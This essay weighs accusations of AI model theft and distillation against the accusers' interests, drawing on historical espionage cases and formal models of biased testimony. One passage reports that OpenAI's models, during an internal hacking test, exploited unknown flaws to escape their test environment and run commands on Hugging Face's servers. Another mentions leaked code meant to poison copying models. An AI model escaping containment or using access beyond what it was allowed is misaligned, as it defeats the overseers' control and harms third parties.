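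OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation without waiting for anyone else to expose it. Investors see an accusation of distillation as evidence that rivals want to copy the product, but they see a break-in as evidence that the company failed to secure its systems. We should therefore expect developers to report distillation more readily than intrusions, which makes the lack of any confirmed theft of weights less reassuring than it seems.

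California's SB 53 only partly fixes this. It makes developers report stolen weights to the state when the theft results in death or injury, so a spy who took a model and used it quietly would not trigger a report.

### Denials from China

China's government and companies have the clearest interest in playing the threat down, since they face the sanctions. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations in the White House's April 2026 memorandum "groundless" and said they were attacks on the progress of China's AI industry. In September, Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

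State media offer more argument, some of which readers can check. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He described the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder", meaning that Anthropic was ahead and wanted to stop others from catching up. People's Daily Online argued that the United States inflates the threat to win looser regulation at home and export controls abroad.

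| Argument | What readers can check | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation is common in the AI industry | American developers use it, and Kratsios accepts legitimate uses | True, but the complaint is about false accounts |
| Anthropic misused other people's data | It agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion | True, but irrelevant to what Alibaba did |
| American groups pay people to spread fear of China | WIRED reported such payments by Build American AI | Well supported for that group |
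| Chinese firms trained on lawful data | Only the firms' own records could settle it | Unproven |
| The accusations serve to hold China back | Anthropic openly wants chip controls that would slow Chinese developers | Partly true, but the accusations could still be accurate |

The Global Times article also contains mistakes. It quotes Elon Musk saying Anthropic paid "multi-billion dollar settlements", then gives the correct figure of $1.5 billion a paragraph later. It reports the expert's view that Anthropic is using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the only company documents it cites are a letter and a blog post, neither of which is a court filing.

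The fourth argument matters most, and Chinese firms could address it by letting an independent auditor examine where their training data came from. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, although the newspaper sided with the company.

Beijing also gains from alarm about American technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Such warnings help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and hurt Chinese internet companies that would rather buy from Nvidia.

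### Did Washington hold back for the summits?

Officials who want a trade deal have a reason to keep quiet about theft. Trump and Xi met several times in 2026, so one can compare the government's actions with the diplomatic calendar.

| When in 2026 | What Washington did | Nearby diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| January | Eased licensing for H200 sales | Followed a 2025 summit |
| April | Accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation | Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing |
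| June | Held off putting DeepSeek and over 100 other firms on the Entity List | Reportedly to avoid friction |
| July | Threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 | Two months before Xi's visit |
| September | Accused six firms in a joint advisory | The month of Xi's visit |
| October | Sanctioned five firms tied to Linwei Ding | Between two meetings |
| November | Tightened rules on chips in overseas data centers | The month the presidents met in Shenzhen |

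Officials did not noticeably delay the warnings. Two of the strongest came close to the time of a presidential visit, when an official eager to please Beijing would have waited. Washington was slower to penalize leading Chinese developers than to issue warnings. The reported reason for the delay in June was diplomatic. In July there was also an outcry from Silicon Valley, so diplomacy was at most one reason for the delay.

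The July order to remove DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies may be another example of delay. It became public only after Xi's visit, though nobody has shown that the visit was the reason.

Enforcement against smuggling may be the better test. Public Citizen's *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* blames the department that licenses chip exports, though Public Citizen is an advocacy group with its own campaign against the industry. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Vouching for Huang would make it awkward for the administration to investigate Nvidia aggressively.

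### When alarm and reassurance both pay

Most of what each party said in 2025 was predictable from what it stood to gain. Anthropic warned about smuggled chips, and Nvidia called the warnings tall tales. Each company had reason to take its position whether smugglers were moving a handful of chips or hundreds of thousands.

A financial interest in a claim isn't enough to refute it. Anthropic says chips are being smuggled, Nvidia denies it, and each has a financial interest in its position. If those interests refuted both claims, chips would have to be both smuggled and not smuggled. A critic who applies the argument only to Anthropic avoids the contradiction, but has chosen a side before looking at any evidence.

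Comparing the sums of money doesn't show who is right either. Nvidia has far more at stake in China than Anthropic has ever earned from warning about it, but a larger incentive to mislead doesn't make a statement false. The truth also doesn't have to lie halfway between two interested parties. For example, Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion was wrong.

Indictments, seized shipments and Megaspeed's unopened boxes did more to settle whether smuggling occurs than anything the two companies said about each other. Huang's admission also helped because it went against his interests, although by then he had little choice. There is no comparable public evidence on whether model weights have been stolen, and the developers who would be the first to find any have reasons not to disclose it.

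## What happened in earlier campaigns against rival nations' technology firms?

Earlier disputes over foreign technology firms are much older than the one over smuggled chips, and courts, police or intelligence agencies have published some of their findings. Somebody stood to gain from the accusation in each dispute, so these cases can help test whether an accuser's interest is a sign that the accusation is false.

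### Hitachi and IBM's secrets

In the early 1980s Hitachi sold computers that ran IBM's software, so it needed to know what IBM would build next. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations* reports that in late 1981 IBM learned that someone had stolen confidential technical documents, and it went to the FBI. The FBI set up a fake consulting firm in Silicon Valley, and IBM supplied real secrets as bait, including design information for its top computer. According to Time's *Now, from the FBI*, a Hitachi engineer met an undercover agent in Connecticut, used a false badge to enter a computer room, and photographed a new IBM storage device.

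FBI agents arrested three Hitachi employees in June 1982, when they came to collect more documents. Hitachi had paid $622,000 in all.

IBM gained from the case because Hitachi was a direct competitor. Trade tensions were rising, and the newspaper Asahi Shimbun wrote that even some Americans considered the operation highly political. Hitachi's lawyers planned to argue entrapment, but the FBI said it had taped the engineer admitting that a failed deal could mean "real trouble for Hitachi". The company pleaded guilty the following February. Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty* reports a fine of $10,000, less than 2 percent of what Hitachi had paid for the secrets.

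IBM could win far more by pursuing its own claims. Time reported that IBM had accused another Japanese company, Fujitsu, of copying its operating software, and that Fujitsu eventually paid $833 million to use the software.

Prosecutors charged Hitachi and its employees, not the Japanese government. Some politicians still saw a national plan behind such episodes. In a House speech titled *The Japanese Conspiracy* (Bentley, 1989), Maryland Republican Helen Bentley read from a book of the same name that described Japanese businesses and their government jointly targeting American industries.

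### Toshiba Machine and Soviet submarines

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. The machines were the company's own products, so the case involved no theft, but Japan had agreed not to supply them. The United States, Japan and most NATO members kept a common list of goods to withhold from communist countries, through a committee known as COCOM. Kongsberg, a company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied control equipment and software. The machines could shape large propellers very smoothly, which makes a submarine quieter and harder to track.

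The accusation, which became public in March 1987, was true. COCOM banned sales of milling machines that could move along more than two axes, so Toshiba Machine disguised machines with five and nine axes as two-axis ones. It admitted falsifying the documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A Tokyo court fined the company about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences.

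*The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified essay by a CIA analyst who worked on the case, recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's findings to argue for much more spending on submarines. Members of Congress angry about the trade deficit used the findings against Japan.

Senior State Department officials at first bypassed their own Japan specialists to confront Tokyo faster. When the findings began to hurt the administration's case against sanctions, the analyst writes, they wanted less attention and insisted that every assessment reflect the view of all the intelligence agencies, knowing that this would slow things down. They changed their approach because their aims had changed, not because the evidence about the milling machines had weakened.

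The importance of the sale was much harder to establish. US officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived. According to King's College London, estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Toshiba, which had $2.3 billion in American sales at risk, said a French company, Forest Line, might have sold the Soviets similar machines first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but Norwegian police soon found that Forest Line and other European companies had also diverted sensitive technology. The police counted 140 Kongsberg control devices that reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, mostly through other European firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Senate staff pressed the governments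 of France, Italy, West Germany and Britain to investigate. But public anger centered on Toshiba. Bown's *The Return of Export Controls* (2023) recalls nine members of Congress smashing Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

The campaign did improve export controls, although the Soviet Union kept the machines. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, strengthened its screening of exports and raised the criminal penalties. Congress imposed sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg in 1988 but weakened them, Bown writes, partly because the US military depended on some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's missiles.

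In August 1987 the CIA also told officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself, not just its subsidiary, had been sending microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied it. One official told the analyst that Colin Powell had left a briefing worried about how weak the case was, while another said the United States had sent troops abroad on weaker evidence.

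### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

In October 1986 Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling California chipmaker from which much of Silicon Valley had grown. Fairchild's executives had gone to Japan looking for a rescuer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987). Opponents did not accuse Fujitsu of wrongdoing in pursuing the deal.

Officials told Reuters that selling Fairchild to Fujitsu could leave the US military too dependent on a foreign supplier for missile and aircraft parts. Fairchild did about 40 percent of its business with military contractors, so the worry had some basis. But Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French oil services company Schlumberger. Opponents of the sale could answer that Fujitsu competed with American chipmakers and Schlumberger did not, but that argument is mainly about commercial competition rather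 than military supply.

Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige hinted at national security while stressing the need to protect American chipmakers, Time reported. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US says it will get tough with Japan on trade*, he also complained that Japan would not buy American supercomputers. Refusing the sale might have put pressure on Japan, but it would not have made missiles safer. The Treasury and State departments favored the sale, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor.

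Fairchild's president, Donald Brooks, said the biggest opponents of its sale to Fujitsu were his competitors, who kept bringing up national defense. Brooks wanted the sale, so he was not neutral, but a competitor did benefit when the sale failed. Fujitsu and Schlumberger abandoned the deal in March 1987, before any agency had reached a decision. Later that year National Semiconductor, an American rival, bought Fairchild for about $122 million, Tech Monitor reported. Fujitsu had offered an estimated $225 million for most of the company, although National Semiconductor's purchase left out some unused plants.

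The government had lacked a good legal way to stop the sale on security grounds. In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio provision, which lets the president block a foreign takeover. White House press secretary Marlin Fitzwater later said the president must find credible evidence that the buyer "might take actions" that threaten national security, so the government doesn't have to show that the buyer has already done anything wrong.

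### Huawei

Cisco, the largest American maker of internet equipment, sued Huawei in January 2003 for copying its software and manuals. Huawei was selling similar routers for much less, so Cisco had a strong commercial reason to sue, but it was also right that Huawei had copied some of its code. Huawei withdrew the affected routers and changed its products, and Cisco dropped the suit in 2004.

Officials were more worried about spying. In October 2012 the House intelligence committee concluded that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence, and it urged American companies to buy from other suppliers. The committee complained that the companies gave evasive answers. Its public report documented no case of Huawei using its equipment to spy for China, though some of the committee's material was in a classified annex. The Washington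 Post reported that week that Cisco had been circulating marketing material about Huawei and national security.

The NSA had already looked for its own evidence of links between Huawei and the Chinese army. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters to find such links and to learn how to spy on other countries through the equipment they bought from the company. The published documents did not show that it had found any links, but they made the American fear more plausible by showing that the NSA itself saw Huawei's equipment as a good way to spy.

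The United States brought criminal charges against Huawei in 2019. A year later it added charges of racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*. Huawei could point to signs that the case was political. In December 2018, after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request, President Trump said he would intervene in her case if that helped him get a trade deal with China.

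On November 24, 2026, after an 11-week trial, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracies to steal trade secrets, commit bank fraud and violate sanctions, according to *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026). The jury acquitted the company of obstruction and of racketeering, the lead charge, with which prosecutors had tried to show that Huawei's whole business was corrupt.

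*Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) describes allegations that a person working for Huawei photographed the circuits of a competitor's device at a Chicago trade show, and that a Huawei worker took a robotic arm from another company's lab to measure it. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, blamed a few of its more than 200,000 employees and said much of the material was already public. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

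The verdict supports Cisco's old complaint much better than it supports the House committee's fear. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Huawei stole for Beijing, and the trade secret charge had nothing to do with spying on phone calls. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that there is still no publicly confirmed case of the Chinese state spying through a Huawei backdoor. US officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly reach mobile networks through the access built in for police wiretaps. Huawei denied the claim, which was only about its ability to gain access. British inspectors found serious flaws in Huawei's products and attributed them to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state.

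An accusation against a foreign firm can hurt a competitor that it seems to help, if that competitor also has customers in the firm's home country. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung all stood to win contracts that Huawei could no longer compete for. But when Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, the chief executive of Sweden's Ericsson lobbied against the ban because he feared that China would retaliate against his company.

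The restrictions kept Huawei out of major American networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment, mostly in rural areas, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Sharma reports that the work was still unfinished in September 2026 and that Huawei remained the world's largest telecom equipment vendor. Huawei has also become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

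### Kaspersky and TikTok

Kaspersky, a Moscow company, makes antivirus software, which can read nearly every file on a computer and send suspicious ones to the company that makes it. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. The department cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the intelligence agencies demand help from companies.

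News reports soon alleged that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said the software had collected the files while looking for malware and that it had deleted them. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle this. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld Congress's own ban as a reasonable precaution, so the government did not have to prove any wrongdoing. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales to anyone in the United States, and Kaspersky passed its American antivirus customers to a competitor, UltraAV.

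Officials similarly argued that Beijing could force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to hand over Americans' data or change which videos they saw. In 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists to try to find out who was leaking to them. No public evidence showed that the Chinese government had asked for this. The Justice Department also conceded in court that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

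The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta, which owns the competing service Instagram, had paid a consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law because of the risk to users' data. A group of investors that included Oracle took control of the American business in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

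### Does an accuser's interest predict a false accusation?

Huawei appears twice in this table because the evidence that it stole trade secrets is so much better than the evidence that it spied.

| Case | Occurrence | Attribution | Importance | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | Proven by a guilty plea | The company and its employees | Valuable secrets, but little public measure of the harm | A $10,000 fine, plus IBM's civil claim |
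| Toshiba Machine | Proven and admitted | The company, selling to a buyer linked to the KGB | Disputed, with estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion | Stricter Japanese controls and diluted US sanctions |
| Fujitsu and Fairchild | No wrongful act alleged | Does not arise | Feared military dependence, never tested | Fujitsu withdrew and a US rival bought Fairchild |
| Huawei: trade secrets | Jury conviction, which Huawei will appeal | The company, with no finding about the state | Several large US firms among the victims | Sentencing due in 2027 |
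| Huawei: spying through equipment | No publicly confirmed case | Unproven | Serious if it happened | Exclusion from US networks and costly replacement |
| Kaspersky | Disputed | Russian state role alleged but not publicly proven | Serious, because of the software's access to files | A ban on US sales |
| TikTok | Tracking of journalists admitted; manipulation for Beijing not shown | ByteDance employees, with no state role shown | Large possible exposure of data | New owners for most of the US business |

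Earlier cases show that accusers with something to gain are not always wrong. IBM and Cisco were each accusing a competitor, and both had sound evidence. The Pentagon wanted money for submarines, but Toshiba Machine had in fact sold the milling machines.

These earlier campaigns cannot show whether accusers with something to gain are wrong more often than other people, because every case had such accusers. That comparison would also need accusations from people with nothing to gain.

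The kind of accusation predicts the result better than how much the accuser stood to gain. IBM complained about particular documents and Cisco about particular lines of code, so investigators could look for evidence and judges could weigh it. The warnings about Fairchild, Kaspersky and TikTok were mostly about what a foreign company or government might do later. Such a warning can be reasonable, but a lack of known incidents doesn't refute it, and a ban makes it harder to find out whether it was right. Somebody could check the accusation that Moonshot used false accounts to distill Claude, but the warning that China will steal model weights is about the future.

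The seven cases in the table probably make the accusers look better than a random sample would. Cases become famous when they lead to arrests, trials or bans, while accusations that officials quietly drop leave much less of a record. Secret evidence could also change some of the entries. The House committee's annex on Huawei remains classified, and the government gave the courts classified material about TikTok that the public hasn't seen.

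Most of these companies also differ from a thief of AI models in that they were selling something. Toshiba Machine sold its own machines, and Kaspersky and TikTok offered software that Americans chose to install. Only Hitachi and, in its trade secret case, Huawei took American technology without permission. Courts found both guilty, but neither court found that a government had told them to do it.

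## Does showing who profits weaken the evidence, or only its interpretation?

IBM stood to gain from accusing Hitachi, and Hitachi was guilty. Someone who had rejected the accusation because of IBM's interest would have committed the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim solely by where it came from. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose the election otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, and taking it at a cost to her campaign wouldn't have made it right.

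A closely related mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, in which a critic dismisses a view because the speaker benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within the law. The owners want that result, but the studies may still be sound.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), defines the term more narrowly, applying it to attacks on people whose conduct contradicts their argument, such as a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child would be wrong to conclude that the parent's argument is worthless, but may reasonably ask whether the parent is sincere. Two of Walton's questions about such attacks are just as useful when the complaint is about profit. The first is whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility. The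 second is whether the critic is concluding that the speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false.

### When listeners have to take someone's word

Credibility matters most in testimony. *Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?*, an article on personal attacks, explains that in such cases "the person is the evidence". Outsiders have to trust Anthropic when it says that certain accounts belonged to Moonshot's staff, so the company's interests are relevant. But it makes no difference who pays for an argument if anyone can check the reasoning, as they can with Anthropic's argument that a thief who steals a model's weights also gets the benefit of the chips that trained it.

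Pointing to someone's interests isn't always a fallacy. The essay *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* discusses a 2005 talk on climate change where the speaker showed a slide saying that almost all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. Someone later suggested that such a remark is usually a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the speaker agreed that this was the point. The essay concludes that an allegation of bias can properly put listeners on guard but does not prove the other side wrong.

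An allegation of bias can also defeat the argument that there must be some truth to claims of Chinese theft because so many officials, companies and researchers believe them. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, which means inferring that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. A critic can fairly offer another explanation, such as shared funding or careers that depend on the subject. If that explanation is at least as good, the agreement is no longer strong evidence. But the critic has removed only one reason to believe in the thefts and hasn't shown that they didn't happen.

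### How much a biased warning is worth

Probability makes it possible to say how much an interest should matter. A warning is evidence of a threat to the degree that the speaker is likelier to give it when the threat is real than when it isn't. In symbols:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if real) ÷ P(warning if not real)

Suppose a listener initially thinks a threat has a 50% chance of being real. The table shows how each of four imaginary speakers would change that belief.

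| Speaker | Warns if the threat is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Biased toward alarm | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never silent |
| Perverse | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The biased speaker's warning multiplies the odds that the threat is real by only 1.5, while the careful speaker's multiplies them by 8. A listener who started at 50 percent and took the speaker for careful should therefore drop from 89 percent to 60 percent on learning that the speaker was biased. This large drop reflects a change in the strength of the evidence, not only in how people interpret it. But the listener still has slightly more reason to believe in the threat than before the warning. Even a speaker who always warns would leave the listener at 50 percent.

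A warning is evidence against a threat only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no threat. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. He notes that a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but still right about half the time. An AI developer could be anti-reliable if it hid real break-ins out of embarrassment and warned about spies only when its servers were safe. OpenAI did keep its 2023 break-in quiet, but nobody has shown that any developer does both.

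When a speaker biased toward warning stays silent, that silence is almost as informative as a careful speaker's, because the biased speaker would probably have warned of a real threat. Listeners who ignore a company because it always wants more alarm will miss the evidence in its silence.

People may find it hard not to discount a source too heavily when it stands to gain from its claims. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant. A reader who distrusts China's government or large AI companies may go from giving their statements little weight to believing the opposite.

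### What a biased speaker can still communicate

The table treats a speaker's habits as fixed, but speakers choose their words knowing that the audience will discount them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this situation, which economists call cheap talk because the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it.

Jiang (2025) works through the standard case in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides for an accounting course at Duke University. Applied to AI theft, the case assumes that the true seriousness of a theft, *m*, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. An official who hears about the theft wants to respond with a force *y* equal to *m*. The company reporting it knows *m* but wants a response of *m* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side dislikes a response in proportion to the square of its distance from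 the one that side wants.

The company can't credibly report an exact number. If the official believed it, the company would add *b* to the truth. The official would learn to subtract *b*, and the company would then add more. A vaguer report can survive, however. Suppose the company says only "minor" or "serious", and the dividing line is at *a*. The official responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is *a*/2 for "minor" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "serious". The company will use the words honestly only if, when the truth is exactly *a*, it is indifferent between the two responses. Its preferred response, *a* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

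*a* + *b* = (2*a* + 1)/4, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3, so "minor" means 0 to 0.3 and "serious" means 0.3 to 1. As the bias grows, the line moves toward zero and reaches it at a bias of 0.25. From then on, the company calls every theft serious and the official learns nothing. With a smaller bias, the company can credibly use more words, such as three at a bias of 0.05.

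Even at a bias of 0.1, the two words remove about 63 percent of the official's uncertainty, measured as the variance of *m*. "Minor" is the more precise word, since it covers less than a third of the scale and "serious" covers the rest. Reassurance from a company biased toward alarm is therefore more precise than its warnings. If a company is biased toward reassurance, as Nvidia was about smuggling, the official learns more from an admission that the problem is serious than from a denial.

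None of this works unless the official knows the direction and size of the bias, which is a good reason to publish who funds whom. The official also has to listen. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's words mean nothing, the listener ignores them, and neither has a reason to change. If the public dismissed every warning from an AI company as a sales pitch, the companies would have little reason to choose their warnings carefully.

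Some speakers want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a seller who wants to make a sale. Wolitzky shows that even they can communicate something by comparing. In one example, a seller has two goods, and a customer will buy at most one. Each good is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the customer. The customer doesn't believe "this is excellent", but can believe "this one is better", because the seller gains equally from selling either. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and helps the customer too.

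A security agency that always wants a larger budget might be believable when it says that dishonest employees are a bigger danger than foreign hackers, if it would get the money either way. An AI developer that competes with Chinese firms gains more from alarm about some kinds of thieves than others, so its ranking of those threats deserves less trust.

### Evidence that speakers can show or hold back

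*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that the opposite extreme from cheap talk is verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. The study of this case began with separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

An audience can also learn from a company's decision to withhold evidence. Suppose several companies each have records of a theft, and the strength of those records as evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each company can publish its records or keep quiet. If they all kept quiet, the audience would assume an average strength of 50, so any company with stronger evidence would publish it. The audience would then know that the silent companies were all below 50 and would assume an average of 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only companies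 with no evidence stay silent, and the audience treats silence as an admission that they have none.

The unravelling argument gives people reason to doubt a developer that accuses a rival of theft without releasing its logs, but only if releasing them wouldn't harm the developer. Suppose publishing would expose customers' data or detection methods, and that this would harm the company as much as losing 20 points of belief. A company with evidence of strength 40 would then gain nothing by publishing. It would end up at 20 after subtracting the harm, and the audience already assumes 20 for a silent company because every company below 40 keeps quiet. A silent company could therefore still have fairly good evidence, with a strength of up to 40.

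To infer much from a party's silence, the audience must also know that the evidence exists. Anthropic certainly has logs, so outsiders can infer something from its decision not to publish them. Nobody outside the US government knows whether the NSA has an intercepted message about Beijing's role, so outsiders can't infer much from not seeing one. The Chinese firms also have records of what they trained their models on, and they have not opened those to an auditor either.

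Most real claims are stronger evidence than a statement someone could lie in without risk, but weaker than a verified log. Senate testimony is one example, because a witness can lie to the committee but lying is risky.

### From account logs to remedies

The four parts of the theft claim depend on the judgment of interested parties to very different degrees.

Whether the copying or theft happened can depend least on the accuser's judgment. Logs can record which account sent which prompt, when, and how the customer paid, and an auditor with no stake in the dispute could inspect a sample. The auditor would still need some judgment, because a software company that uses a model heavily may look like a distiller. For now, outsiders have only Anthropic's description of its logs, so even this part rests on the company's word. A court verdict is better evidence. Google's interest in the case hardly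 mattered once a jury had convicted Linwei Ding of stealing its files, because his lawyers could question Google's witnesses and the jurors had nothing to gain.

Attributing a theft to the Chinese government requires more inference than showing that it happened. Payment records or staff profiles may connect an account to a company, but connecting the company to the government usually requires evidence of what officials knew or wanted. In Ding's case, the FBI and Judge Chhabria agreed that he took the files but disagreed about whether he had acted for China. The FBI's stake in that claim was a reason to check it, and the judge's ruling allowed people to do so.

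Estimates of how much distillation matters rest mostly on judgment. No log can show how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot had never used Fable. The people who know most about this work for Anthropic and Moonshot, and both companies have a large stake in the answer. Some of it could be measured. The government study that Sokhansanj proposes would examine whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether the copies keep the original's safeguards, and whether models that are already free would help a developer just as much. A laboratory could, for example, train the same base model with and without a frontier model's answers and compare the results. Until somebody does this, outsiders have little reason to rely on either company's estimate.

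A proposed remedy is an argument, so in principle people can assess it without trusting whoever proposed it. But it usually includes a forecast that they can't check yet. Anthropic predicts that chip controls will preserve the American lead, while Nvidia predicts that chip sales will keep China dependent. Each company may sincerely believe the forecast that suits it.

Interest matters to remedies for another reason. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem*, a teaching page, notes that judges must withdraw from cases where their personal interests could influence the decision. A judge who owns shares in a company in the case might rule correctly, but the other side shouldn't have to rely on that. Likewise, a critic can accept everything Anthropic says about false accounts and still object to a law that lets developers define the offense through their own terms of service.

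### Accurate reports and a misleading picture

Interests also influence which true things people report. In Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a salesman chooses to show a customer a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost, and the chart may be accurate.

Suppose there are 100 incidents of AI theft in a year, of which Chinese firms cause 30 and employees, criminals, American competitors and other countries cause 70. If developers publicize 80 percent of the Chinese incidents and 10 percent of the others, the public hears of 24 Chinese incidents and 7 others. Chinese firms then appear to cause 77 percent of incidents, when their real share is 30 percent. Checking the reports one by one would not reveal the mistake, because every report is true.

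The real shares are unknown, but the public accusations have visible omissions. Anthropic's account of distillation in February 2026 and the security agencies' advisory in September named only Chinese firms. Elon Musk separately admitted in court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. There may be a good reason to single out the Chinese campaigns, since they were reportedly very large and used false accounts. Still, someone who read only the accusations would think that distillation was a Chinese practice.

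Some serious security failures have not involved Chinese theft. Stout describes one that OpenAI, to its credit, disclosed on July 21, 2026, the day before the White House accused Moonshot of distillation. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's own models used several previously unknown software flaws to escape their test environment and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. Stricter rules on Chinese models would not have prevented this.

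Lohn also mentions a leak of Anthropic's code that spring. The code included a routine meant to poison models built to copy the company's product, and he assumes that Chinese readers would have noticed it. A company that thinks only about foreign hackers may neglect leaks like this one.

Hearing from more speakers helps to some extent. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model companies and political campaigns that choose which facts to reveal, and find that the effects depend on how much the speakers compete and how wary their audience is. Competition does little to expose break-ins that a company keeps quiet, because its rivals rarely know about them. Lohn suggests that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to order AI developers to report breaches. If the order covered every breach, whoever was responsible, companies would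 have much less power to choose which ones the public hears about.

### Testing an interested claim

Statements against interest are unusually good evidence. Suppose a company would admit to a fault 30 percent of the time if it were guilty and 2 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought the company was 50 percent likely to be guilty should raise that to 94 percent after it admits the fault. Jiang's slides describe a similar result for stock analysts, some of whom secretly want to push up a share's price. Investors can believe analysts' bad news but not their good news, because an analyst with that motive wouldn't invent bad news.

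A speaker's interest isn't always obvious, however. Musk's testimony about xAI was an embarrassing admission, but he also made the practice sound normal by adding that everyone did it. Michael Kratsios more clearly spoke against his own interest in his April memorandum when he conceded that distilled copies fall short of the originals, because this made the threat he was describing look smaller.

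Independent confirmation is valuable even when every speaker is biased. Five speakers like the biased one in the table, each relying on separate evidence, would together multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise a listener's confidence to 88 percent, almost as high as one careful speaker would. If all five were repeating the same company's blog post, the listener's confidence should stay at 60 percent. Where each organization got its information therefore matters more than how many organizations support a claim. The agencies' advisory on distillation repeated at least one of Anthropic's findings, so the two don't fully count as separate sources.

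Agreement between opponents is even better evidence. Wolitzky describes models in which a listener can get the whole truth from two informed speakers with different biases by responding to any disagreement in a way that both would hate. Congress can't easily do that to Anthropic and Nvidia. But Jensen Huang now accepts that smugglers are moving Nvidia's chips, so the two companies agree on something that Nvidia had good reason to deny.

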